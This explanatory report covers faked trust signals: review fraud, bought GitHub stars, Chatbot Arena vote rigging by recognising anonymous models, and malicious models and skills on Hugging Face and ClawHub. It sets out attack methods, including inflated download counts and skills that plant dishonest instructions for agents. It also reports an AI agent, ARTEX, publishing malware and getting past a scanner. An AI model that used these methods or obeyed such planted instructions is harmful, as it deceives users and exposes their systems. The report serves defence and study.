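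The method assumes that users of the two sites feel the same way about independent hotels. If TripAdvisor attracted people who liked them more, independents would get more good reviews there without any faking. But that preference wouldn't easily explain the extra bad reviews for their neighbours. The study is therefore good evidence that an open site attracts more fakes, although it cannot show how many either site has.

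Requiring a booking before a review makes fake reviews cost money and links them to a named payer. An owner who books their own hotel gets most of the money back, but Expedia has the credit card details and can look for patterns. An owner who wants to post a fake bad review of a rival has to pay the rival for a room. On Amazon, this protection fails because sellers recruit many real people, each with their own account and card.

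The restaurant site Yelp relies more on software that filters out suspicious reviews. *Fake It till you make it* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) uses the filtered reviews, about 16% of all restaurant reviews, as a stand-in for fraud. Boston University reports that the worst offenders were restaurants trying to offset bad reviews, that chains cheated least, and that some restaurants posted bad reviews of competitors. As in the hotel study, the restaurants that cheated most had the most to gain. The filter can hide honest reviews and miss well-written fakes, so the true share could be higher or lower than 16%, although the university's article says that "at least" that share was fake.

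### Six million suspected stars on GitHub

GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, lets users star a repository to publicly bookmark it or show approval. Many programmers check star counts when they choose software. Merchants sell stars for $0.10 to $2 each, often in batches of 50 or 100. Users also trade stars with each other, and some companies have offered gifts for them.

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, built a detector called StarScout and applied it to records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024. It works in three steps:

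1. It looks for accounts that starred one repository and did almost nothing else.
2. It looks for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same 10 or more repositories together. Each repository must have received stars from at least half the group within 30 days.
3. It keeps only repositories where suspected stars numbered more than 50 in some month, made up more than half of that month's stars, and account for over 10% of the repository's total.

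The first two steps found six million suspected stars. The third reduced this to 3.81 million stars, given by about 301,000 accounts to 18,617 repositories. The smaller figure is better evidence of deliberate campaigns because fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars in a month, but they were concentrated. In July 2024, almost 17% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had signs of a campaign.

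Most of the promoted repositories were probably malware. By January 2025, 90% of them were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Their names typically promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. One repository had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake, and contained a program that stole cryptocurrency. The team also examined several hundred repositories that were still online and classed 23% as spam or phishing and another 17% as AI projects, many of them research code or start-ups' products.

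Fake stars attracted few real ones. A 10% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with about 0.7% more real stars the next month and 0.3% more the month after, followed by a decline. The same increase in real stars was associated with 3.6% more real stars the next month. These are correlations, and maintainers who buy stars may also neglect their software.

A decline after two months might discourage a start-up, but it hardly matters to someone spreading malware. About 84% of the promoted repositories were active for less than ten days, so their owners had usually left before the stars could become a liability.

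Other signals seem harder to fake. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared in an archive of GitHub's trending list, although the archive covered just five programming languages. Only 229 had packages in registries such as npm and PyPI, and about 70% of those packages had no other package in the registry depending on them. A dishonest publisher could create dependent packages too, but that takes more work than buying stars.

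Package downloads are a poor substitute for stars. Npm says it counts every successful request for a package file, including those from automated build servers and sites that copy the registry. A program that requested one file per second would add about 2.6 million downloads a month. The registry could ignore repeated requests from one address, but a company's build server may legitimately fetch the same package thousands of times. People can inflate download counts on model hubs and agent registries too.

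### Recognising an anonymous model

Chatbot Arena asks visitors to submit a prompt, shows them answers from two anonymous models and lets them vote for the better one. It then calculates scores that best explain all the votes so far, using the Bradley–Terry model. If two models score *a* and *b*, the chance that users prefer the first is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

A model with a lead of 100 points should therefore win about 64% of the time.

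The anonymity is meant to prevent people from voting for a favourite. But models differ in their wording and layout, and a program trained on their answers can learn to recognise them. A developer can also watermark its own model's answers with a hidden statistical pattern. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time.

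The attacker's next problem is that, with 190 models and two in each comparison, a particular model appears only about 1% of the time. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that moving up one place this way takes more than 10,000 comparisons for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one. Only about 200 of every 20,000 comparisons would involve the model.

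Min and colleagues found a more efficient method, which uses every comparison. Suppose the attacker wants to promote model T, which ranks just behind model R. If R appears against another model, the attacker votes for the other model. If neither T nor R appears, a vote can still help T. A vote for some model S raises S's score, and every model that has faced S then gets credit for a tougher opponent. This tends to help T if S makes up a larger share of T's past comparisons than of R's. The attacker's software calculates which vote would improve T's position most.

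The team tested vote rigging on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models, so that no false votes reached the real site. A few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve some models' ranks. In one demonstration with about 27,000 new votes, Microsoft's Phi-3-small rose by 15 places with rigging and by one without it. At half a minute per vote, 500 votes would take just over four hours and 27,000 would take 225 hours, although software could do most of the work.

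This shows that the scoring method is vulnerable, not that anyone has rigged the real ranking. In the most favourable tests, the attacker knew the models' names and had the full voting record. The operators already limited daily votes from each internet address, looked for unusual voting patterns and discarded votes when a reply revealed the model's name. Min and colleagues told the operators about the weakness in September 2024 and, after testing several defences, concluded that stronger ones were needed. Huang's team worked with the operators, who were adding logins and tests to keep out automated voters. Logins make fake voting harder only if accounts are hard to obtain.

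### Publishing only the best score

A developer can also improve its ranking without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied.

The best of several uncertain scores is usually too high. If someone tests ten identical models and each score has a typical error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points above the true score. A company that tests only one model doesn't get this advantage.

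In the researchers' simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. Random error would have to be around 65 points to produce this increase alone, so much of it probably reflects real differences between variants. That part of the gain is legitimate if the company releases the model it tested, because choosing a better model is ordinary product development. But the researchers also submitted several private variants to the real arena and found that this could improve a developer's ranking even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

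Closed models also appeared in more comparisons than open ones, and the operators removed fewer of them, so developers of closed models received more data about what the arena's users liked. This imbalance and the private testing are evidence that small differences in rank are unreliable when some companies had more attempts and more data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) draws a broader conclusion than the evidence supports, that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users.

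The operators disputed parts of the analysis, replying that testing helped developers find the version people preferred and that other companies weren't treated unfairly when one chose to submit more models. This answers the complaint about access better than the statistical one, because a score chosen from many attempts needs a correction even if every company was free to do the same.

The leaderboard's operators had already tightened their policy after a dispute over Llama 4. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place for an experimental version of its Maverick model that it had adapted for conversation, but released a different version for download, which later ranked 32nd. The operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said that Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer. If leaderboards published the hash of the tested weights beside each score,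 users of open models could check that they had downloaded the version that was tested.

### What one fake buys

The amounts in the table are not directly comparable, because some studies measured sales and others only counted reviews or ranks.

| Signal | Cost of one fake | Measured gain | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon review | The product plus Amazon's fees, about $13 in the example | Higher ratings and sales for one to two months | Deleting reviews and closing the groups that sell them |
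| TripAdvisor review | About $5 from a hired writer | Seven extra positive reviews for some hotels; the effect on bookings is unknown | Requiring a booking, as Expedia did |
| GitHub star | $0.10 to $2 | Slightly more real stars for up to two months | Deleting fake accounts and giving their stars less weight |
| Chatbot Arena vote | A prompt and a click, plus software to recognise models | Up to 15 places in one simulation | Logins, voting limits and tests for automated voters |
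| Private model test | Preparing another variant, for companies with access | About 100 points from ten variants in a simulation | Limiting private tests or publishing every result |

The $5 price comes from advertisements that Mayzlin and colleagues saw on Fiverr. Language models can now write a plausible review for almost nothing, so most of the cost comes from getting an account, making a purchase or avoiding detection. Platforms have some control over those costs but little over the cost of the text.

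### The US rule on fake reviews

A government can make fakes more expensive by punishing the people who buy or sell them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, adopted a rule for this in August 2024. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect that October. According to the National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), it prohibits six practices:

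- writing, buying, selling or publishing fake reviews;
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative;
- reviews by company insiders who don't disclose the connection;
- company-controlled sites that pose as independent reviewers;
- suppressing bad reviews through threats or misleading selection;
- buying or selling fake signs of social media influence, such as followers and likes.

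The FTC can ask a court for more than $53,000 per violation. According to its answers to common questions, review brokers and advertising agencies can be liable as well as the business that hires them.

Enforcement began slowly. DLA Piper (2025) counted one case under the rule by December 2025, against Growth Cave, and ten warning letters. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) gave recipients five business days to explain how they would comply. In December 2025 the agency also withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service that customers could use to produce reviews. A company that provides a general writing tool may therefore face less risk of enforcement than one that sells fake reviews.

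The first large case of 2026 concerned TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. In April the FTC alleged that the company's employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on its website, and that it had used automated profiles to comment on social media. The FTC's final order requires TruHeight and its two owners to pay $750,000 of a $4 million judgment, because they could not afford the rest. In May the government sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised local repair businesses that did not exist. The company had no technicians of its own, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

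In the largest recent settlement, the online clothing retailer Shein agreed on 24 November to pay $100 million over allegations about delivery times, the origin of its cotton and its product reviews (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Shein did not admit liability, but the order prohibits it from suppressing negative reviews.

Review platforms can also be dishonest. Before Shein's settlement, the FTC had charged Sitejabber with inflating its business clients' average ratings and review counts, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews*. Checking individual reviewers would not have helped customers in that case.

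Penalties deter companies only if enforcement is likely. If TruHeight had 3,000 fake reviews, its $750,000 payment would come to at most $250 per review, since some of the money may have been for the false health claims. For a company with a 1% chance of the same penalty, the expected cost would be at most $2.50 per review, half of what a hired writer charges.

The rule might also cover a company that buys GitHub stars to sell its software. BCLP's *What the FTC's final rule means for fake indicators* (2024) lists likes and saves among the signs of influence that the rule covers, and stars are similar. The rule applies if the buyer could use the signs to exaggerate its importance for a commercial purpose and knew, or should have known, that they were fake. It is less useful against anonymous malware publishers, who are already breaking more serious laws and may be in another country.

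### Honest people flagged by mistake

A detector with a low error rate can still flag many honest projects if cheating is rare. StarScout found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that other researchers had documented. Suppose a site has 10,000 projects, of which 200 bought stars. A detector that catches 81% of those 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 162 projects that bought stars and 98 that didn't, so 38% of the flagged projects would be honest.

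Nobody knows StarScout's false-positive rate, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a particular star is genuine. Deletions offer indirect evidence. Among repositories flagged only because of accounts with little activity, GitHub had deleted 14% of those flagged before the third step was applied and 79% of those still flagged afterward. The third step therefore made the detector much more selective. But a deletion doesn't prove that the owner bought stars, since GitHub may have removed the repository over copyright or malware.

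The team calculated that even if 99% of its findings were right, about 180 repositories would be wrongly flagged. It therefore avoided naming projects unless they were obviously malicious. It reported 130 phishing repositories to GitHub, and all of them were gone by August 2025. It did not individually report the owners of other suspicious projects. GitHub has private information, such as IP addresses, that could help confirm or reject a suspicion.

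A published detection rule can also give an attacker a way to harm a rival. Suppose an honest project has 300 stars and gains 30 a month. If someone bought it 100 more for $10, the purchased stars would make up 77% of that month's new stars and 23% of the total. If StarScout recognised the accounts behind them, the project would meet all three of StarScout's criteria for a fake campaign, even though its maintainer hadn't bought any stars.

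The harm from a mistake depends on what the platform does next. If Chatbot Arena discards an honest vote, the voter loses almost nothing. Yelp hides a filtered review from the main page and leaves it out of the restaurant's rating. This can hurt a small restaurant with few reviews, but readers can still find the review. Deleting a project or publicly accusing its owner does more damage and is harder to undo.

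A platform can immediately stop counting suspicious stars in its rankings, which removes their benefit whether the maintainer or a rival bought them. It can then check the repository for malware and ask the maintainer for an explanation before taking further action. The security company Socket took a similar approach with StarScout's results, alerting customers whose software included a flagged package so they could review it themselves. The alert appeared for 283 of about two million software inventories, few enough for a person to look at each one.

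## Do downloads, likes and rankings protect users of model hubs and agent marketplaces?

Downloads, likes and rankings gave users little protection in 2026, and sometimes led them to malware. A fake OpenAI model topped Hugging Face's trending list in May. On ClawHub, the skills marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw, researchers twice pushed a test skill to the top by inflating its download count. The hubs' scanners missed several malicious uploads that outside researchers later found.

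### What a download count measures

Hugging Face's documentation says that the site counts requests for one file in a repository, usually the configuration file, so that downloading a model with many files isn't counted many times. A request counts even if the program only checks whether the file has changed. A server that reloads the same model every hour can therefore add to the count all day, although its owner chose the model once.

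ClawHub counts downloads of a skill's package. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* explains that the site limits requests from each internet address or user, and counts each one at most once an hour per skill. Under that rule, a single computer could still add 24 downloads a day to a skill's count.

Neither number measures how many people installed, kept or examined the item. On ClawHub, skills with more downloads also appeared higher in the search results, so the count affected which skills people saw.

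### The fake Privacy Filter

On Hugging Face, an account named Open-OSS uploaded a repository that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's document about the model. The main difference was an instruction to run a program from the repository. On Windows, that program downloaded and ran others, the last of which stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed without a visible error.

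The repository reached first place on the trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer examined the names of the accounts that liked it:

| Pattern of the account name | Accounts |
|---|---|
| First name, surname and three digits | 504 |
| Adjective, noun and four digits | 153 |
| Anything else | 10 |

HiddenLayer concluded that the first two kinds of name were machine-generated, and that both the likes and the downloads were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Real people sometimes choose such names, so one account's name isn't enough to show that it is fake, but it seems unlikely that 98.5% of a genuine audience would have names that fit just two patterns. Some of the accounts also followed another publisher, anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories containing a nearly identical malicious program. At the lowest price merchants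 charge for a fake GitHub star, 667 likes would have cost about $67.

The evidence about the downloads is less direct. Downloads averaged almost four a second for 18 hours, a high rate for an unknown publisher, but HiddenLayer had no comparable breakdown of where they came from.

Nobody has published the number of victims. Downloading the files was not enough to infect a computer, because the user also had to run the program on Windows. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had done so to treat the whole computer as compromised. If scripts made nearly all of the 244,000 requests, there may have been only a handful of victims, but first place on the list also put the fake in front of many real users. Hugging Face could narrow the estimate by reporting how many separate addresses and accounts downloaded the files, and the attacker's server records would show more.

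### Two test skills at the top of ClawHub

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a user's own computer and can handle email, calendars and files. To add a new ability, the user can look for a skill on ClawHub or ask the agent to find one.

Early in 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless test skill there and inflated its download count to more than 4,000, which made it the most downloaded skill on the site. Developers in seven countries then ran it.

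Silverfort, a security company, repeated the idea on a larger scale in March. Its researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email and meetings that also sent them the user's name and the computer's network name. They presented this code as ordinary usage reporting, and no check identified the skill as malicious. A flaw in ClawHub let them bypass the site's limits and add downloads. They requested more than 20,000 downloads, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category.

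Over the next six days they recorded about 3,900 executions in more than 50 cities, including some at public companies. One person could run the skill many times, so there may have been fewer victims than executions. The experiment also had no comparison skill with an honest count, so it can't show how many of the 3,900 executions were due to the ranking. It is still good evidence that an unknown publisher could get code onto many strangers' computers in under a week. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it within a day.

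The fix stopped that way of inflating the count. It didn't change what a download measures, and someone with enough addresses could presumably still add false downloads more slowly.

### How much of ClawHub was malicious?

The number of malicious skills found depends heavily on who counted and when. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes an audit of every skill on the site at the start of February. An OpenClaw agent named Alex did much of the work and narrates the report, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. *ClawdPwned*, a workshop study from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, examined a slightly smaller collection and found far fewer malicious skills.

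| Audit | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49, "likely" | 1.9% |

Unit 42 cites an even higher estimate from the security company Bitdefender, about 17% of the skills it analysed in the marketplace's first weeks.

Different collections and definitions probably explain much of the gap. Koi counted every copy in a mass campaign, and a study that started after some of those copies had disappeared would find fewer. *ClawdPwned* also judged skills against a general list of security risks for language models. Its abstract reports that 92.4% of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, but no whole number of skills out of 49 gives that percentage, so the figure must describe some other group.

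Of the 341 malicious skills Koi found, 335 seemed to belong to one campaign. The attackers published many near-copies under names with random endings, including 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube tools and 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's. Each came with instructions to install another program first, which was the malware.

These shares describe the catalogue, not what people installed. By Koi's count, a skill picked at random in early February had about a 12% chance of being malicious, but few people pick at random. The campaign also shows that an attacker can get attention without a good reputation by filling the catalogue with copies, which will appear in many searches even if none ranks first.

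### Impostors on Hugging Face

A second campaign on Hugging Face, which began in September 2026, left better evidence of real victims than the fake Privacy Filter did. Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, on the Russian site SecurityLab, that the security company Pluto Security had found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 model and targeted people who run models on servers with powerful GPUs. If a user allowed a repository's custom code to run, the code installed a program that secretly mined cryptocurrency for the attacker.

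The most popular impostor, which contained no model, had 28,412 recorded downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto warned that a download does not necessarily mean an infection. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per recorded download. Pluto also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

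Pluto's evidence doesn't settle whether the attacker faked any of those downloads or whether servers made them by fetching the model repeatedly.

In November an AI agent published malicious repositories. The security company JFrog traced them to an agent called ARTEX, built to attack computer systems and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to ThreatRoundup. On 24 November a new account published a supposed version of Llama 3.2 that stole passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the malware sent the agent's secrets to a repository on Hugging Face. JFrog learned much about the agent from this leak, which included its OpenAI key, a database password and its list of tasks.

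The agent then made nine small test repositories. Five hours after the first model appeared, the same account, under a new name, published a second. This model had no weights, and its design avoided the check for dangerous pickle files. Hugging Face disabled everything the same day. Both places where the agent stored stolen data were empty, so JFrog knew of no victims apart from the agent.

This campaign never became popular, and the second model seemed to search for one company's systems, so it is weak evidence about rankings. But it shows that software can now publish, test and try again, all in an afternoon. Nobody knows who directed the agent, or how much that person did.

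### Which defences worked?

Hubs have several defences besides popularity. The table sets each one against the cases.

| Defence | What it caught or limited | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scanning | Known malware and dangerous file types | The Qwen2 impostors, the agent's second model and five ClawHub skills |
| Verified organisations | Nothing automatically, but the fake Privacy Filter had the wrong account name | Users who looked only at the title and ranking |
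| Minimum account age | Accounts less than a week old, on ClawHub | A few older accounts that published hundreds of skills |
| Takedown | All 13 of the agent's repositories in a day | 19 new Qwen2 impostors within days of the first removals |

Scanners work best when the malicious part is in the upload itself and resembles a known threat. Hugging Face runs scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, and Antipov reports that both checked for known malware and risky file formats but missed what the impostors' Python code did. The hub can't simply ban Python code in uploads, because some models need it to load. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, treat the danger as a result of the flexibility that makes these hubs useful.

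ClawHub began to scan skills after the first reports in February, using the malware service VirusTotal and its own tool, ClawScan. Unit 42 then looked for what still got through between February and May, and found five malicious skills that people could still download:

- Two supposed assistants for financial traders told users to install a password stealer first, just as the skills in February had done. In mid-May one had a "Pass" verdict and the other had no verdict.
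- A third skill had 22 megabytes of filler after the malicious instructions, and many scanners skip unusually large files. VirusTotal called it clean.
- A fourth gave financial advice and made the agent recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission.
- The last one had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought a new token at the lowest price before allocating any to them.

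The skill with the filler is the most embarrassing case, because it was still available two months after JFrog publicly described it in March. The two financial schemes were harder for a malware scanner to recognise, since they worked by giving the agent dishonest instructions. The advice skill also fetched its product list from the publisher's website each time it ran, so neither a scan at publication nor a signature on the skill could cover a list that the publisher could later change.

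Unit 42 didn't say how many skills the scanners had blocked, so we can't tell from the five misses how well the scanners worked overall. ClawHub removed all five skills and banned their publishers. NVIDIA began helping ClawHub with screening in June, after the period studied.

A verified badge is simpler to check. The genuine Privacy Filter came from OpenAI's account, so a user who checked the account name above the model, not just the description, could have rejected the copy from Open-OSS. But the trending list ranked that copy above every verified company's releases, so the badge would have been more useful if it had affected the ranking. A badge helps less against the Qwen2 impostors. Volunteers often make small test versions of well-known models, so a missing badge would have looked normal, as it would for the clinic's volunteer.

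Account age was a weak barrier on ClawHub. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish. An attacker could register early or obtain an older account. The rule also didn't limit what an account could do afterwards. According to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub*, the security company Acronis traced 575 malicious skills to 13 accounts, two of which published 334 and 199 of them. If each new account could publish only three skills in its first month, the same campaign would have needed 192 accounts.

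Such a limit might also have slowed the AI agent on Hugging Face, which created its 13 repositories within a day. But attackers can get more accounts and manage them with software. In December attackers published 3,501 applications on Hugging Face and 1,559 GitHub repositories to advertise fake game cheats, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (2026).

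Hubs have usually taken down malicious repositories quickly once somebody reported them, but finding them often takes luck. Pluto discovered the first Qwen2 impostors because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared a few days later. When Antipov's report was published, one copy was still online under another account. The six anthfu repositories fetched their commands from the same web address as the fake Privacy Filter and dated from 24 April, almost two weeks before HiddenLayer reported that fake. If someone had reported the six repositories earlier, the hub could have searched new uploads for that address.

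OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink's *OpenClaw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills in Major Supply Chain Attack*. Reporting helps mainly with crude fakes that users can recognise.

Hubs could also keep new uploads off their most prominent lists for a few days. A three-day wait would have kept the fake Privacy Filter off the trending list until well after HiddenLayer found it. However, people use the list to find new releases. A hub could exempt organisations whose identity it has checked, but that would favour large companies over honest newcomers.

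### Do agents make manipulation pay better?

Agents that choose by popularity probably make a false ranking more valuable, although nobody has measured by how much. When OpenClaw needs a skill, it searches ClawHub and chooses from the results by name, summary and score. At the time of Silverfort's test, the score depended on how well the skill matched the request and how many downloads it had. The researchers asked their own agent for a skill to manage email and calendars. The agent picked their malicious skill and gave its score, the highest in the results, as the reason.

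That was one agent and one request, so it doesn't show how often agents would make the same choice. Download counts mislead people too, but people choose in different ways. One reads the reviews, another recognises a publisher's name and a third picks the second result because its description is clearer. Many copies of one agent, with the same model and instructions, are likely to make the same choice.

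Suppose 1,000 users a day need a calendar skill, and an attacker earns $1 each time someone installs a malicious one. Pushing the malicious skill to first place in the hub's rankings costs $500, and the hub removes it after a day.

| Who chooses | Share who take the top result | Attacker's income | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | $200 | −$300 |
| Agents | 80% | $800 | +$300 |

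The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a fake ranking that once lost money can become profitable even if its cost doesn't fall. Agents may also shorten the time the attacker needs. Because agents can find, install and run a skill in one step, with all the access their owner has given them, a takedown after a day comes too late for more of the victims.

Fake downloads can also lead to real ones. If agents install the top skill, their downloads raise its count, and the next agent sees a higher score. ClawHub's hourly limit doesn't stop this, because the downloads come from many different users. Once this has begun, deleting the fake downloads may not be enough to move the skill back down the ranking.

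Agents could, however, be much better than people at checking. People rarely read a skill's code before installing it, whereas an agent could read all of it in seconds, and Koi's audit shows that an agent can find malicious skills when asked to look. But agents don't usually check unless told to, as Shan found with coding assistants and signatures. Silverfort built its checking tool, ClawNet, as a plugin that runs at every installation, because a model might not follow a skill's instructions to check. ClawNet still relies on a model to judge the code, and that model might mistake a thief's program for usage reporting.

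Agents are also easier to change than people. If ClawHub took raw downloads out of the score, every agent that relied on the score would immediately stop following downloads. The site could instead count long-standing accounts that still use a skill after a month, which would be slower and more expensive to fake. A good new skill would then start near the bottom. Friedman and Resnick found that honest newcomers must bear this same burden wherever people can take new names for free.

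## Can AI agents be identified and rated across organisations?

A company can already prove that an agent acts for it, but strangers' ratings of agents have so far been nearly useless. In the most complete study of a public agent registry, one extra review, costing between 0.25 and 6 cents, was typically enough to give an agent a high score.

An agent offered as a service runs on its operator's computers, so customers see only its name, its web address and the answers it gives them. They have no file to hash or scan, as they would with a downloaded model or skill.

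### What the name refers to

Suppose the clinic wants an outside agent to translate letters for its patients. The agent's identity could attach to any of four things:

| What is identified | What this helps with | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Finding test results for the same model | The instructions, tools and operator |
| The model with its instructions and tools | Predicting how the agent will behave | The operator, and whatever the agent reads |
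| One running instance | Finding out what went wrong in one job | Little, but the instance may last only minutes |
| The person or company responsible | Complaints, refunds and legal claims | Everything technical |

Most ratings attach to a name that the operator controls, which is a poor guide to the first two. Suppose the translation agent has 500 ratings with an average of 4.8 stars. Its operator switches to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes, and new customers give it 3 stars on average. The agent keeps its name, address and old ratings. After 50 new ratings the average is still about 4.6, and it falls to 4 only after 400.

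Separate ratings for each version would expose the change sooner. But each new version would start with no ratings, and the clinic would have to rely on the operator to announce updates, because customers can't normally see which model is answering. It makes more sense to hold the company responsible across all versions and to treat ratings of old versions as weaker evidence about the new one.

### IDs for running agents

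*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which for a chatbot is roughly one conversation. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane but also leads to information about every plane of the same type. An agent's ID could link to test results for the whole system, past incidents involving the same user, and any other instances the agent has started. If an agent launched 1,000 copies to send personalised propaganda, those links would help an investigator find the original.

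An attacker can falsify an agent's ID in three ways. They can alter a genuine ID on its way to the recipient, which an encrypted connection prevents. They can invent an ID and attribute it to a trusted company, which a signature prevents. They can also attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To prevent this, the company has to tie the ID to the agent's actual messages. Even with these protections, the recipient has to trust the company that wrote the ID.

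The paper recommended only limited experiments, for example with agents that make payments. A payment service could restrict how often agents without IDs use it, but should not shut them out. The proposal works best when a company runs the agent for its customers, since the company can issue the IDs. Someone who runs an open model at home can leave the ID out or write their own.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later added the link to a legal person. A service would check who someone is, then tie that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate ties a car to its registered keeper. The name needn't be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only for a legal claim, or confirm only that a real person is responsible.

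It may also be possible to trace an agent that nobody registered. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how an investigator can plant distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent searches its records for the canary to find the customer's account. A fixed string of characters worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide. For owners who might filter or rewrite what the agent reads, the researchers put the canary into the meaning of the text, so that removing it also makes the agent worse at its task. The method depends on a supplier that keeps records and cooperates, so it wouldn't work for a model running on the owner's own machine.

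### Signed cards, registered names and signed requests

The designs in use mostly identify a company or a web address. One is the agent card, part of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in 2025 for communication between agents. The Linux Foundation now governs the protocol, whose supporters include Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, according to Tyk's *A2A protocol*. An agent's operator publishes the card at a standard address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses where other agents can reach it and the login methods it accepts.

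An attacker could copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that customers send their work to the attacker. A signature prevents this if the customer checks it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the operator's software puts the card into a fixed layout and signs it, and the customer's software rebuilds that layout to verify the signature. Both signing and verification are optional, as AG2's *Card Signing* points out.

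As with a signed model, the customer still has to decide whose keys to accept. Ghumare adds that A2A has no standard registry for finding agents. A dishonest operator can also sign a card that contains hidden instructions for the model that reads it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, whose protocol connects agents to outside tools, runs an official registry of tool servers. The registry ties each server's name to an account or a web domain. According to the project's documentation, a GitHub user called alice can publish only under names that begin with io.github.alice. The owner of example.com can publish under com.example after adding a record to the domain's settings or a file to its website. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its GitHub name, because ordinary members could otherwise overwrite its servers.

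This makes it harder to impersonate a known company, but anyone can register a new domain, or take over an expired one, and publish a harmful server under it.

Ordinary websites also need to identify agents, because a shop may want to admit a customer's shopping agent and block other automated visitors. The internet company Cloudflare supports a scheme called Web Bot Auth, in which an agent's operator publishes a key on its own domain and the agent signs each request. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025. A shop can use the signature to confirm that a request came through OpenAI's service, but not to find out which customer sent the agent or what the customer asked for.

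In a February 2026 concept paper on agent identity, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked how organisations should identify agents, limit what they can access and record what they do. NIST drew mainly on existing login and authorisation standards. The paper mostly covered agents that an organisation runs itself, which are easier to judge than agents run by unknown parties.

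| Design | What it identifies | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | A running instance | Research proposal |
| A2A card | A service at a web address | In use, with optional signatures |
| MCP registry | The publisher of a tool server | Running, but still labelled a preview |
| Web Bot Auth | The company that operates the agent | In use by some large operators |
| NIST's concept paper | Agents within an organisation | Early guidance work, not a standard |
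| ERC-8004 | A token on a blockchain | In use since January |

Of these, only ERC-8004 has a built-in way for strangers to rate agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

### A public registry with 173,473 agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for listing and rating agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it, its reputation registry stores feedback, and its validation registry stores the results of independent checks. Anyone can register an agent without a company's approval.

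For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
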